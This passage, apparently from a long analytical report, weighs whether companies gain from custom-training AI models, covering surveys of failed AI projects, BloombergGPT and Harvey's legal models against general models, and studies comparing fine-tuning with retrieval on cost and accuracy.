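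McKinsey's survey is far larger and more recent, but it measures returns and doesn't examine individual failures. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, even though the proportion of companies using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%. But 80% of individual workers said AI made them more productive.

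About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their companies had fundamentally redesigned the way they work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Their companies were also more likely to have a structure that links scattered data, which helps a model find facts without being trained on them. These are correlations in a group of 92 people, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work. The published results also don't separate companies that train their own models from those that don't. Still, such a close association between reorganising work and success would be odd if custom training were what most companies lacked.

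Other recent surveys and forecasts also point mainly to management. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* discusses McKinsey's report alongside one from the consultancy Accenture, which found that companies were adopting AI faster than they changed their processes. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, November 2026) covered a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

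| Source | Causes it names | Closest match to "the model doesn't know our business" |
|---|---|---|
| NANDA paper by Challapally and colleagues | Reluctant staff, output quality, poor design, weak executive support, bad fit with workflow | Tools that don't retain feedback or context |
| RAND's 2024 interviews | Misunderstood problem, lack of suitable data, pursuit of the newest technology, weak infrastructure, tasks too hard for AI | Data scientists who don't know the business |
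| McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues | Old ways of working; running costs, which limit AI use at one company in five | None |
| Accenture, in ITPro | Unchanged processes, outdated IT systems | None |
| Gartner's forecast, in PPC Land | Rising costs, unclear business value, weak risk controls | None |
| Report covered by Hale | Unclear goals | AI without a connection to the right data |

Only the NANDA paper comes close to TechCrunch's diagnosis, and even in that paper, staff reluctance to use new tools ranked above any complaint about the model. A custom model would make some of the other causes worse. A company with unclear goals can't write the tests that training requires, and a company short of skilled staff will struggle to maintain a model for years.

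### Poor data

Patience doubted that most companies had clean enough data for Forge. He thought Mistral's tools for collecting and cleaning data would make a project easier to start but wouldn't fix how the company governs its data. He cited a survey of data decision-makers in which 42% of respondents spend over half their time maintaining data. People in that role naturally spend a lot of their time managing data, and the figure doesn't show how many projects failed as a result.

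Even so, poor data damages training at least as much as retrieval. Suppose the bottling firm keeps four copies of its valve manual in different folders, and three of them still have the old torque of 12 newton-metres. A search may well return one of the outdated copies, but the engineer can see which document the answer came from and may notice its date. A model trained on all four copies will probably learn the old figure because it appears most often, and nothing in the model's answer would warn the engineer that the figure is out of date.

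### Three ways to lack company knowledge

A complaint that the model "does not know our business" can describe three different situations, and the surveys don't separate them.

Sometimes nobody has written the knowledge down. A senior engineer at the bottling firm may know that in humid plants F-2317 usually means a faulty sensor, but may never have mentioned it in a report. Neither search nor training can recover that knowledge, so somebody has to ask her. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes researchers who watched a company's AI team try to draw out this kind of expertise. Of the two projects they compared, a tool for distributing products across the supply chain succeeded, and a later one for raising shops' sales relative to their payroll costs failed. Since the same people worked on both, their technical skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The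 team depended on the cooperation of employees who knew the work, which a better model would not have supplied.

Training may have an advantage when a company's records reflect knowledge only indirectly. If thousands of old service reports mention both humid plants and replaced sensors, a model trained on them might learn the connection even though nobody ever stated it. An agent with access to the same reports could count the cases, but only if someone asked it to look for a pattern or included that task in its instructions.

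In other cases the knowledge is in a document that never reaches the model, such as a manual behind a dealer login that the company's chatbot can't get past. Much of what NANDA's interviewees complained about fits this description, including having to supply context by hand and ChatGPT forgetting client preferences. The obvious remedy is to give the model access through retrieval or stored memory, which a firm can update more easily than a trained model.

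Training is most directly justified when a model is given the right document and still gets the job wrong. The bottling firm might supply the full reference manual for its machines' control language and get back scripts that don't run. C3 AI's difficulty with its Type System seems to be this kind of problem. More documents won't help in these cases, but training the model on the task might, with working scripts as examples or a simulator to grade its attempts.

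A firm can use a small test to find out which problem it has. An expert can take fifty questions that the firm's AI system got wrong and look for a document that contains each answer. If no such document exists, someone needs to write it. Otherwise, the expert can paste the document into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the fault lay in the search or the permissions, and if it is still wrong, the task is a candidate for training. None of the surveys included a test like this, so they can't show how many of the failed projects a custom-trained model would have saved.

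## BloombergGPT and Harvey: early custom models that general ones overtook

Two early custom-trained models have been compared directly with general ones. The financial data company Bloomberg published a model for finance in March 2023, and the legal AI company Harvey had one for American case law in 2024. Each beat the general models its makers tested it against, and companies still cite both when they argue about custom training.

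### BloombergGPT

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a model with 50.6 billion weights that Bloomberg trained from scratch. They believed that general models could not replace specialised ones in finance, but they also wanted good results on ordinary tasks, so they combined 363 billion tokens of financial text (51%) with 345 billion of general text (49%). Most of the financial text came from web pages. Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts wrote only 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the collection.

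Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 processors and used 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The team stopped at 569 billion tokens, when the model was no longer getting better at predicting text held back for testing. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposed an open alternative, put the cost at $2.67 million and warned that markets change quickly and that retraining such a model is expensive. Bloomberg's financial text ended in July 2022, eight months before the BloombergGPT paper came out.

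BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public financial tests. BLOOM, the best of three general models in the comparison, averaged 54.4 despite having more than three times as many weights. The lead was much larger on five of Bloomberg's internal tests, which involve judging whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. BloombergGPT averaged 62 on these, and the next best model averaged 36. BloombergGPT was also best at matching companies in a text to their stock market symbols, while BLOOM was slightly better at picking out names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BloombergGPT's training data probably included the texts of the internal tests, without the answers.

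The team compared BloombergGPT with three models, BLOOM, OPT and GPT-NeoX, which it chose partly because it could run them itself. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the paper. The paper didn't include a comparison with GPT-4, which a bank choosing a model that spring needed.

### GPT-4 on the same tests

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) supplied much of the missing comparison. The researchers, from Queen's University and the bank J.P. Morgan, ran the July 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight financial datasets, including the five public ones that Bloomberg had used. They also listed the best results from small models that were each trained for one task. The table gives each model's best score. Scores on the two sets of questions about accounts are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are F1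 scores, which penalise both missed items and false alarms.

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
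| Series of linked questions about company accounts | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |
| Single questions about company accounts | not tested | 64 | 78 | 69 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | not tested | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Relations between entities in company filings | not tested | 30 | 47 | 56 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five shared tasks. The gap was widest on news sentences, at 35 points, and nearly as wide on the linked questions, which require a model to find figures in a company's accounts and calculate with them. BloombergGPT won only at finding names, where it scored 61. Its financial training probably wasn't the reason, because GPT-NeoX, a general model, got the same score.

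The comparison is rough. Li and colleagues had no access to BloombergGPT, so they copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper. Their headline test had six labels instead of Bloomberg's nine, so GPT-4's four-point lead there may not mean much. Differences in the test sets probably don't explain the gaps of more than 30 points on news sentences and linked questions.

GPT-4 was already on sale when the BloombergGPT paper appeared, so BloombergGPT was never in the lead. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models did better because they were larger. They also thought OpenAI's training on human feedback would help the models answer questions.

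The last column shows that more specialised models still beat GPT-4 on some tasks. A small model trained to sort headlines beat it by nine points, and an older statistical method beat it by 26 at finding names. That method had trained on agreements very similar to those in the test, and scored 17 when trained on general text instead. In 2023, then, a firm with one narrow, repetitive task and labelled examples had good reason to train a small model for it, while BloombergGPT, an expensive attempt to cover a whole industry, did worse.

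### Harvey's case-law model

Harvey started from a much stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried fine-tuning and retrieval, but neither was good enough for legal research. Co-founder Winston Weinberg said retrieval could answer simple questions about unfamiliar areas of law, but litigators need to find support for an argument. OpenAI and Harvey therefore trained a version of GPT-4 on about 10 billion additional tokens of case law, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States.

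To test its custom model, Harvey showed lawyers at ten of the largest law firms two answers to the same question, one from that model and one from GPT-4. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time. OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses, and Weinberg said every sentence was supported by the case it cited.

The lawyers' 97% preference for the custom model is too strong to dismiss, but it doesn't settle whether training works better than retrieval. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions the lawyers judged or whether GPT-4 could search the case law before answering. If it couldn't, the test compared a model trained on the cases with one relying on its general training. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer, more complete and covered more relevant cases, but a search system might have supplied some of those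 cases too.

Later in 2024 Harvey published BigLaw Bench, which measures how much of a lawyer-quality piece of work a model completes. Harvey scored its own models at 74%, higher than every general model it tested. By December its service ran on OpenAI models including GPT-4 and o1-preview, according to Microsoft's *Harvey makes lawyers more efficient with Azure AI infrastructure* (2024).

In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models outperformed the system it had originally tested, less than a year after the first results. Three of the seven came from companies other than OpenAI. Harvey had adapted all of them to its own software, so the result doesn't show that a lawyer using an ordinary chatbot would have done as well. But general models soon scored high without that adaptation. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that their scores rose from 60% at the time of GPT-4o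 to 90% with GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

Harvey responded by adding models from Anthropic and Google and sending each task to the model that suited it best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was excellent at drafting but struggled with the rules on hearsay evidence. The investment research firm Sacra concluded in *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) that general models had beaten Harvey's "proprietary, fine-tuned legal model" and that the company had stopped presenting itself as the maker of one. Harvey's own post discusses only its earlier system, not the case-law model. The model the lawyers preferred in 2024 was therefore probably, though not certainly, among those overtaken.

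### How quickly a lead disappears

A custom model doesn't improve unless someone trains it again, while the companies that sell general models keep releasing better ones. A lead over GPT-4 was of little use to a law firm that could buy GPT-5, so a firm has to compare its model with the ones on sale now.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast AI models have improved by using the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place them all on one capability scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises from 0% to 100% along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

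Suppose training improves the bottling firm's model at diagnosing faults as much as an extra 0.5 units of capability would. If the firm started from a model as good as the best on the market, general models would catch up in 0.5 ÷ 0.55 years, or about 11 months. If it started from an open-weight model 0.2 units behind, its lead would be only 0.3 units and would last six and a half months. Any time spent testing the model before engineers can use it would use up part of that lead time.

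This calculation works for diagnosis because better general reasoning helps with it, but not for facts such as the meaning of fault code F-2317, which a stronger model still has to get from the manual.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain: it relies on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. At the sixfold rate, matching BloombergGPT would have cost about $445,000 in computing one year later and $74,000 two years later, even if processor prices had not fallen.

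Such rapid progress makes old weights worthless, but it also makes a second attempt cheaper. A firm that starts again from a newer open-weight model gets much of that progress for free. It can also reuse its test questions, training examples and graders, which may have cost more to produce than the training run.

### Harvey trains again

In one 2026 project, Harvey worked with the company Applied Compute to train the open-weight model GLM-5.1 by reinforcement learning on legal tasks. According to ZenML's *Post-Training a Frontier Legal AI Agent Through Full-Stack Optimization* (2026), the trained model met 91% of the grading criteria on Harvey's new Legal Agent Benchmark, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

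In August Harvey announced Tenet, a model it had trained with the company Fireworks AI. Tenet is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey gave the model about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a short request from a partner, a folder of documents and an expert's marking scheme. Another model graded the attempts. The two companies trained Tenet using LoRA on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors over two months, and none of the data came from Harvey's customers.

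A task on the Legal Agent Benchmark counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion, and tasks have about 50 criteria on average. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3. Tenet cost $5.92 per task and the original Kimi K3 cost $5.62, so the cost per passed task was about $30 for Tenet and $52 for Kimi K3. Even so, Tenet came second on the benchmark, and about four in five of its attempts failed at least one criterion.

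Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on Mercor's test of corporate legal work, but some of that improvement came from better software around the model. The lower figure comes from Mercor's own setup. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% without custom training when Harvey ran it in the setup used for Tenet, so training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15.2 points. A firm comparing its custom model with a general one should run both in the same setup. Otherwise, it will credit training with gains that came from the software.

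Tenet was a research preview, and Harvey still had to bring the work into production. Until then, the company had mainly adapted closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (凤凰网, 2026). Investors valued Harvey at $715 million around the time of the case-law model and at $11 billion in March 2026, before Tenet existed. Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* that by September the company had more than 3,000 customers and a valuation of $15.5 billion. A valuation doesn't measure the quality of legal work, but Harvey clearly didn't need its own model to attract customers.

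### How far the lesson reaches

Neither early model was a good test of private knowledge. Almost all of BloombergGPT's training text came from outside the company, much of it from public websites. Most of the public tests included the relevant sentence or accounts in the prompt, so they measured how well a model could read and calculate. GPT-4's success on them is evidence for giving a strong general model the right document, but it is little evidence about whether a model can learn a firm's internal facts through training.

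Bloomberg's internal tests came closer to a company's real work, but Li and colleagues couldn't run GPT-4 on them. *FinGPT* notes that BloombergGPT could also turn an ordinary request into a valid query in Bloomberg's own query language, a skill that none of Li and colleagues' tests measured. The task resembles the problem at Ericsson, where general models had never seen the in-house programming language.

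Case law is public too, so any developer of a general model can train on it. One of the general datasets that Bloomberg used already contained about 11 billion tokens from FreeLaw, a collection of American court opinions, about as much as Harvey and OpenAI added to GPT-4. But the next general model still won't have been trained on the bottling firm's service records.

High scores on BigLaw Bench also don't prove that general models have mastered case-law research, the job for which Harvey built its 2024 model. Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes a harder set of case-law research problems, announced by Harvey in 2026, that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey picked the problems because the models failed on them, so they don't show how often a lawyer would encounter a problem that the models can't solve.

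Harvey has since run an experiment closer to the bottling firm's situation. With the company Engram, it trained a model of 27 billion weights on the files of a fictional law firm, about 100 million tokens. The model processed the files in advance, storing some of their content in its weights and writing a million tokens of notes for its own use. It then met over 15% more of the grading criteria when searching for relevant past work, and used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. Harvey says the model was competitive with leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per query. The notes may have produced much of the gain, and a general model could use notes too. Still, BloombergGPT's failure against GPT-4 is no reason to doubt Harvey's result.

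The two early cases also provide little evidence about firms that keep retraining. Rebuilding Bloomberg's model would have cost millions of dollars, while C3 AI has repeatedly retrained on newer models, and Thomson Reuters argues that many institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. A firm that keeps retraining can regain its lead each time, but it has to pay for every round. Before each one, it should run its tests on the latest general model with the company's documents and tools attached, and it can skip the round if that model passes.

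## Experiments that compare training with retrieval

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a model answers questions about a set of documents better after training on them or when it can search them. In the usual experiment, they train one copy of a model on the documents and have it answer without access to them (closed-book answering). They leave another copy's weights unchanged and give it passages from a search. The copy with search did much better in the early comparisons. By 2026 the trained copy had done better in some, but only after a great deal of preparation and against a simple form of search.

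### Early results

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested models on facts that could not have been in their pre-training data. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, got 48.1% right without further training or retrieval. Continued pre-training on the text raised this to 50.4%, and training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. With retrieval and no further training, the model got 87.5%. Llama 2 7B fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after training on the original text.

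Teaching a model new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about other facts. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

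accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has fully learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44% on the test questions, while one that has fully learned a set of only unknown facts should score about 29%. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts, so this doesn't help a firm that trains a model to teach it new facts.

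Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether training on a field's literature helps at all, but didn't test retrieval. They compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from on 13 sets of medical questions. For each model separately, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the best. They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of cases, worse in 38.2%, and not clearly different in the other 49.8%.

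The general models had probably already trained on much of this literature, since it is public, so the result doesn't carry over to private documents, though the method does. Jeong and colleagues found that using the same prompt for every model, and not accounting for chance differences in scores, made medical training look more useful than it was.

### How rewriting helps

The early experiments gave the models each new fact in only one or a few wordings. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The web supplies that variety for well-known facts, but the torque figure for a filling valve may appear in only one manual. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4 Turbo added variety by writing new text about how the entities in each of 265 articles and short books relate, taking two or three entities at a time. This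 turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, then trained on the new text twice, with some general text mixed in.

The new text contains no new information, so it may seem odd that it helps. The researchers offer a simplified mathematical explanation that treats knowledge as links between things and assumes that a model learns only the links a text states directly. One page of the bottling firm's manual might link fault code F-2317 to the filling valve, and another might link the valve to its seal. A model trained on the manual learns both links but not the one between F-2317 and the seal, which the rewritten text spells out. After t rounds of rewriting, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

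A(t) = p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a(k))ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the documents state, and C is the further share that a reader could work out from them. The links in C fall into groups, where group k makes up a fraction μ(k) of them and each round of rewriting has a chance a(k) of spelling out any given link in that group. Accuracy therefore rises quickly while rewriting spells out the easy links, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C because rewriting can't add links that the documents don't imply.

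Closed-book accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, while training on the original texts lowered it to below 39.5%. Retrieval without training reached 60.4%, and combining training with retrieval reached 62.6%.

GPT-4 scored 86.1% on the same questions when given the whole article. Its advantage came partly from seeing whole articles instead of excerpts, but the search had found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so most of the gap probably came from GPT-4 understanding the text better. Switching to a stronger general model therefore raised the score far more here than the two points that training added to retrieval.

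### Letting the model choose how to study

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a method in which the model decides how to rewrite each document. The model proposes ways of studying the text, such as drawing a timeline, writing a quiz or finding an analogy. It then carries out each proposal, and the results become training text. The researchers generated about 4 billion words with each of several methods and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings.

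| What the model trained on | Wikipedia facts | Filings: finding stated information | Filings: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Nothing, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

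Active Reading worked almost as well as giving the model the document for Wikipedia facts, but not for the filings, where many questions require reasoning or calculation. Lin and colleagues attributed its advantage over the other methods to more varied text, because paraphrases and generated questions were more repetitive. The advantage didn't come from covering more facts, since all the methods soon produced text containing most of the answers.

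Recall fell substantially when the researchers added four or sixteen times as many documents to the training. The mistakes were often plausible. When asked who won an award in 2010, one model named another year's winner, who appeared in the same document. Similarly, a model trained on 300 bottling manuals could give an engineer the torque for a neighbouring machine. The researchers restored the scores by raising the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, and adding much more general text.

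The team then applied the method to the whole of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens and mixing them with a trillion tokens of general text. Training on this mix raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%. The model nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and scored 24.9%, but it still failed on more than three-quarters of the questions.

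### When training overtook retrieval

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to show training convincingly beating retrieval. The researchers found that earlier rewriting methods stopped improving before they matched retrieval's accuracy, even with up to 700 million tokens of new text. Training on an equal mix of generated documents and generated questions and answers removed this limit. The researchers think that documents mainly teach a model facts, while questions also teach it how to recall them. As evidence, they report that questions about patient records helped a model learn the content of unrelated short stories. They also made the generated documents more varied by having the generator focus each one on a particular question.

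The experiments used two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and tested them on stories, patient records and financial filings. The trained model beat the original model with retrieval in five of the six cases. On the stories, Llama scored 68.2% after training and 65.3% with retrieval. The exception was Qwen3 on the filings, where it scored 55.5% after training and 58.8% with retrieval. Singapore's DSO, one of the first Forge users, was among the organisations that supported the work.

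Some of the wins were by only about one percentage point. The search was also basic. It ran once and gave the model eight passages, and if those didn't contain the answer, the model couldn't search again.

### Tests on companies' own documents

Two studies from 2026 used private documents, which makes them more relevant to Forge's customers.

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at BMW on 2,168 sections of car manuals and 3,456 internal reports of vehicle faults. The fault reports, like the bottling firm's records, are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, each unmodified, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both fine-tuning and retrieval. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. With retrieval, an open-weight Llama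 model matched GPT-4o on the manuals.

The researchers calculated what it costs to get one correct answer, including the time of the person asking:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of running the system once, V the cost of checking its answer and H the cost of finding the answer by hand. S is the chance that the system is right, and R is the chance that a person tries again after a wrong answer instead of giving up. BMW's team set V at 10 cents and H at $1. If R is 50% and each run costs 1 cent, a system that is right 40% of the time costs 59 cents per solved question. One that is right 90% of the time costs 18 cents, even if its search doubles the cost of each run to 2 cents. This is why retrieval had the lowest cost per solved question in BMW's tests although it was the most expensive method to run. On the fault reports, the unmodified model cost up to $1.43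 per solved question, more than finding the answer by hand.

But BMW's fine-tuning used very little text. Its training questions and answers were about twice as long as the manuals and about a third as long as the fault reports. Han and colleagues estimated that a model with 8 billion weights needs training text 142 times as long as the original to match retrieval. BMW's result is good evidence against ordinary fine-tuning as a way to teach facts, but it doesn't show how well training on many rewrites of the documents would have worked.

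*Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Beijing District Heating Group and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence turned the company's policies, standards and operating procedures into about 221,000 questions and answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these and about 107,000 general examples, then used reinforcement learning on 56,000 questions that the model still got wrong. Company staff separately wrote a test of 707 questions, which every model answered without access to the documents. The share of acceptable answers rose from 52.8% to 80.1% after fine-tuning and to 91.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 67.8% for GPT-5.4.

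This is strong evidence that training can put a company's knowledge into a model. Reinforcement learning probably worked here because fine-tuning had already taught the model most of the facts. However, "acceptable" includes partly correct answers. On the paper's separate correctness score, the trained model got 78.4%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.4. Training also made the model worse at following instructions. In the last stage, 101 unacceptable answers became acceptable, but 20 acceptable ones became unacceptable, so each round of training requires rechecking answers that were already acceptable.

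GPT-5.4 scored 67.8% without being given the company's heating procedures, so its score mainly shows how much a strong model can guess from general knowledge of heating. The comparison matters less than it seems to, because no company would ask a general model about its procedures without providing them.

Real company files are also messier than most test collections. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) contains about 500,000 documents created for a fictional company, including emails, chat messages and support tickets. Some are misfiled, some are near-copies and some contradict each other. The collection is meant for testing retrieval, but training a model on it would show, as tests on short stories can't, whether the model can learn which of two conflicting torque figures is current.

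### Agentic search and long inputs

Retrieval has improved as well. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave a model tools to search a company's files, open a document, find text within it and summarise its findings. The model could keep searching until it had enough evidence. It answered 92% of FinanceBench questions correctly, within two points of its score when it was given the right evidence directly. Moving from a single search to repeated use of tools made the largest difference.

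Han and colleagues' best result on FinanceBench was 60.2%, from a trained model that also had retrieval. The two studies used different models and may have used different questions, so the gap of about 30 points doesn't measure the value of better search alone. But it suggests that where training narrowly beat a single search, it would not beat an agent running on a strong model.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that retrieval has limits that better search can't remove. A model may fail to look something up when it should, especially when its training is enough to produce a confident wrong answer. It also combines facts from outside documents with its existing knowledge less readily than facts it has learned in training. A firm can largely avoid the first problem by making the system search before every answer. The second is harder to dismiss, because a search only helps if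 some word or idea in the question leads to the right page.

Another approach avoids both repeated reading and changes to the weights. When a model reads a document, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, which it consults while writing its answer. A system can save these numbers in compressed form and load them whenever someone asks about that document. Amazon researchers compared two versions of this method with training, using Qwen3-8B and five collections that included patient records, financial reports and IBM support notes. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, report these average scores for questions about a single document:

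| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No document | 24.9 |
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 |
| Saved numbers, compressed directly (Compaction) | 73.4 |
| Saved numbers, adjusted by training (Cartridges) | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 64.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 |

The results behind these averages differ widely by task. On the IBM support notes, which are close to what the bottling firm needs, LoRA scored 74.3 and putting the document in the prompt scored 74.7. On calculations from financial reports, LoRA scored 49.0 and putting the document in the prompt scored 66.8. The test was also easy for training, because each document had its own set of LoRA weights and the system was given the right set. When the system had to search for the right documents and combine the LoRA weights of three, the score on the IBM notes fell to 23.5. Training one set of LoRA weights on all the notes gave 40.0. Cartridges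 still scored 70.9 with ten documents loaded.

Loading ten documents in this form took 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 for reading the same 120,000 tokens from scratch. A firm that wants a trained model mainly for faster answers could get much of the benefit this way. However, Cartridges reduced the model's scores on general tests by about 6%, with the largest losses in writing code. Compaction caused no such loss but worked badly when several documents were combined.

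### What 50 million tokens would require

If the bottling firm added its service reports and bulletins to its manuals, it might have 50 million tokens. At the ratio used in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, it would have to generate 350 times as much, or 17.5 billion tokens. Training on that text twice would mean processing 35 billion tokens, plus general text to limit forgetting. Generating the text alone would cost $175,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

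Han and colleagues' method needs less. They estimated how much text each size of Qwen3 would need to match retrieval, and the larger models needed much less:

| Model size | Generated text, relative to the original | For 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 813 times | 40.7 billion tokens |
| 4 billion | 177 times | 8.9 billion |
| 8 billion | 142 times | 7.1 billion |
| 14 billion | 102 times | 5.1 billion |

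The researchers estimate the computing as 2MD + 6ND operations, where M is the number of weights in the model that generates the text, N is the number in the model trained on it, and D is the number of tokens. With 70 billion weights in the first model, 8 billion in the second and 7.1 billion tokens, this comes to 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. The researchers trained on the text twice, which raises the total to 1.7 × 10²¹, less than a hundredth of what BloombergGPT used. One Nvidia H100 processor would need about 235 hours at the peak speed the researchers assume. Real systems run well below that speed, and at a fifth of it and $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $3,500.

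The choice of model to write the training data therefore affects the price more than the training does. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) reports a similar price difference for a training set made from Panasonic product documents, which cost about $3.20 to generate with an open-weight model on local hardware and about $330 with Claude Opus 4.6.

These prices make training look easier than it is. The ratios come from curves fitted to experiments that used 265 stories, a collection about a thirtieth the size of the firm's, and at most 88 million tokens of generated text. Lin and colleagues found that recall fell as the collection grew, so the firm might need a higher ratio, a larger model or much more general text. The largest collection that Han and colleagues used, about 22 million tokens of financial filings, was the one on which retrieval beat one of their trained models.

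Someone also has to check the generated text. If the model writing it misreads a torque of 12 newton-metres as 21, it may repeat the error in dozens of documents. When the firm revises one 120,000-token manual, it has to generate about 17 million new tokens and train again.

### Whether the gains add up

A firm can combine the two methods, since a trained model can also search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the experiments that tested each method alone and both together.

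| Experiment | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, recent events | Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining*, stories and articles | Llama 3 8B | 60.4 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| Han and colleagues, stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Han and colleagues, stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Han and colleagues, patient records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
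| Han and colleagues, patient records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Han and colleagues, financial filings | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Han and colleagues, financial filings | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

In 2023, training on simple paraphrases made retrieval worse. With heavier rewriting, training combined with retrieval beat retrieval alone every time, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. The gains were largest on patient records, perhaps because eight retrieved passages often leave out part of a long medical history, which the model can supply from what it learned in training. If so, training would add less for an agent that opened the whole record.

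The gains also depend on the kind of knowledge. Training taught stated facts well when the model saw them in enough forms, and it can teach connections that no single page states. It helped much less with calculations from numbers in a document, for which putting the page in the prompt remained clearly better. None of these experiments tested whether a model could learn a new skill, such as an in-house programming language, so they leave Salamanca's strongest argument for Forge largely untested. C3 AI has run an internal test closer to that problem.

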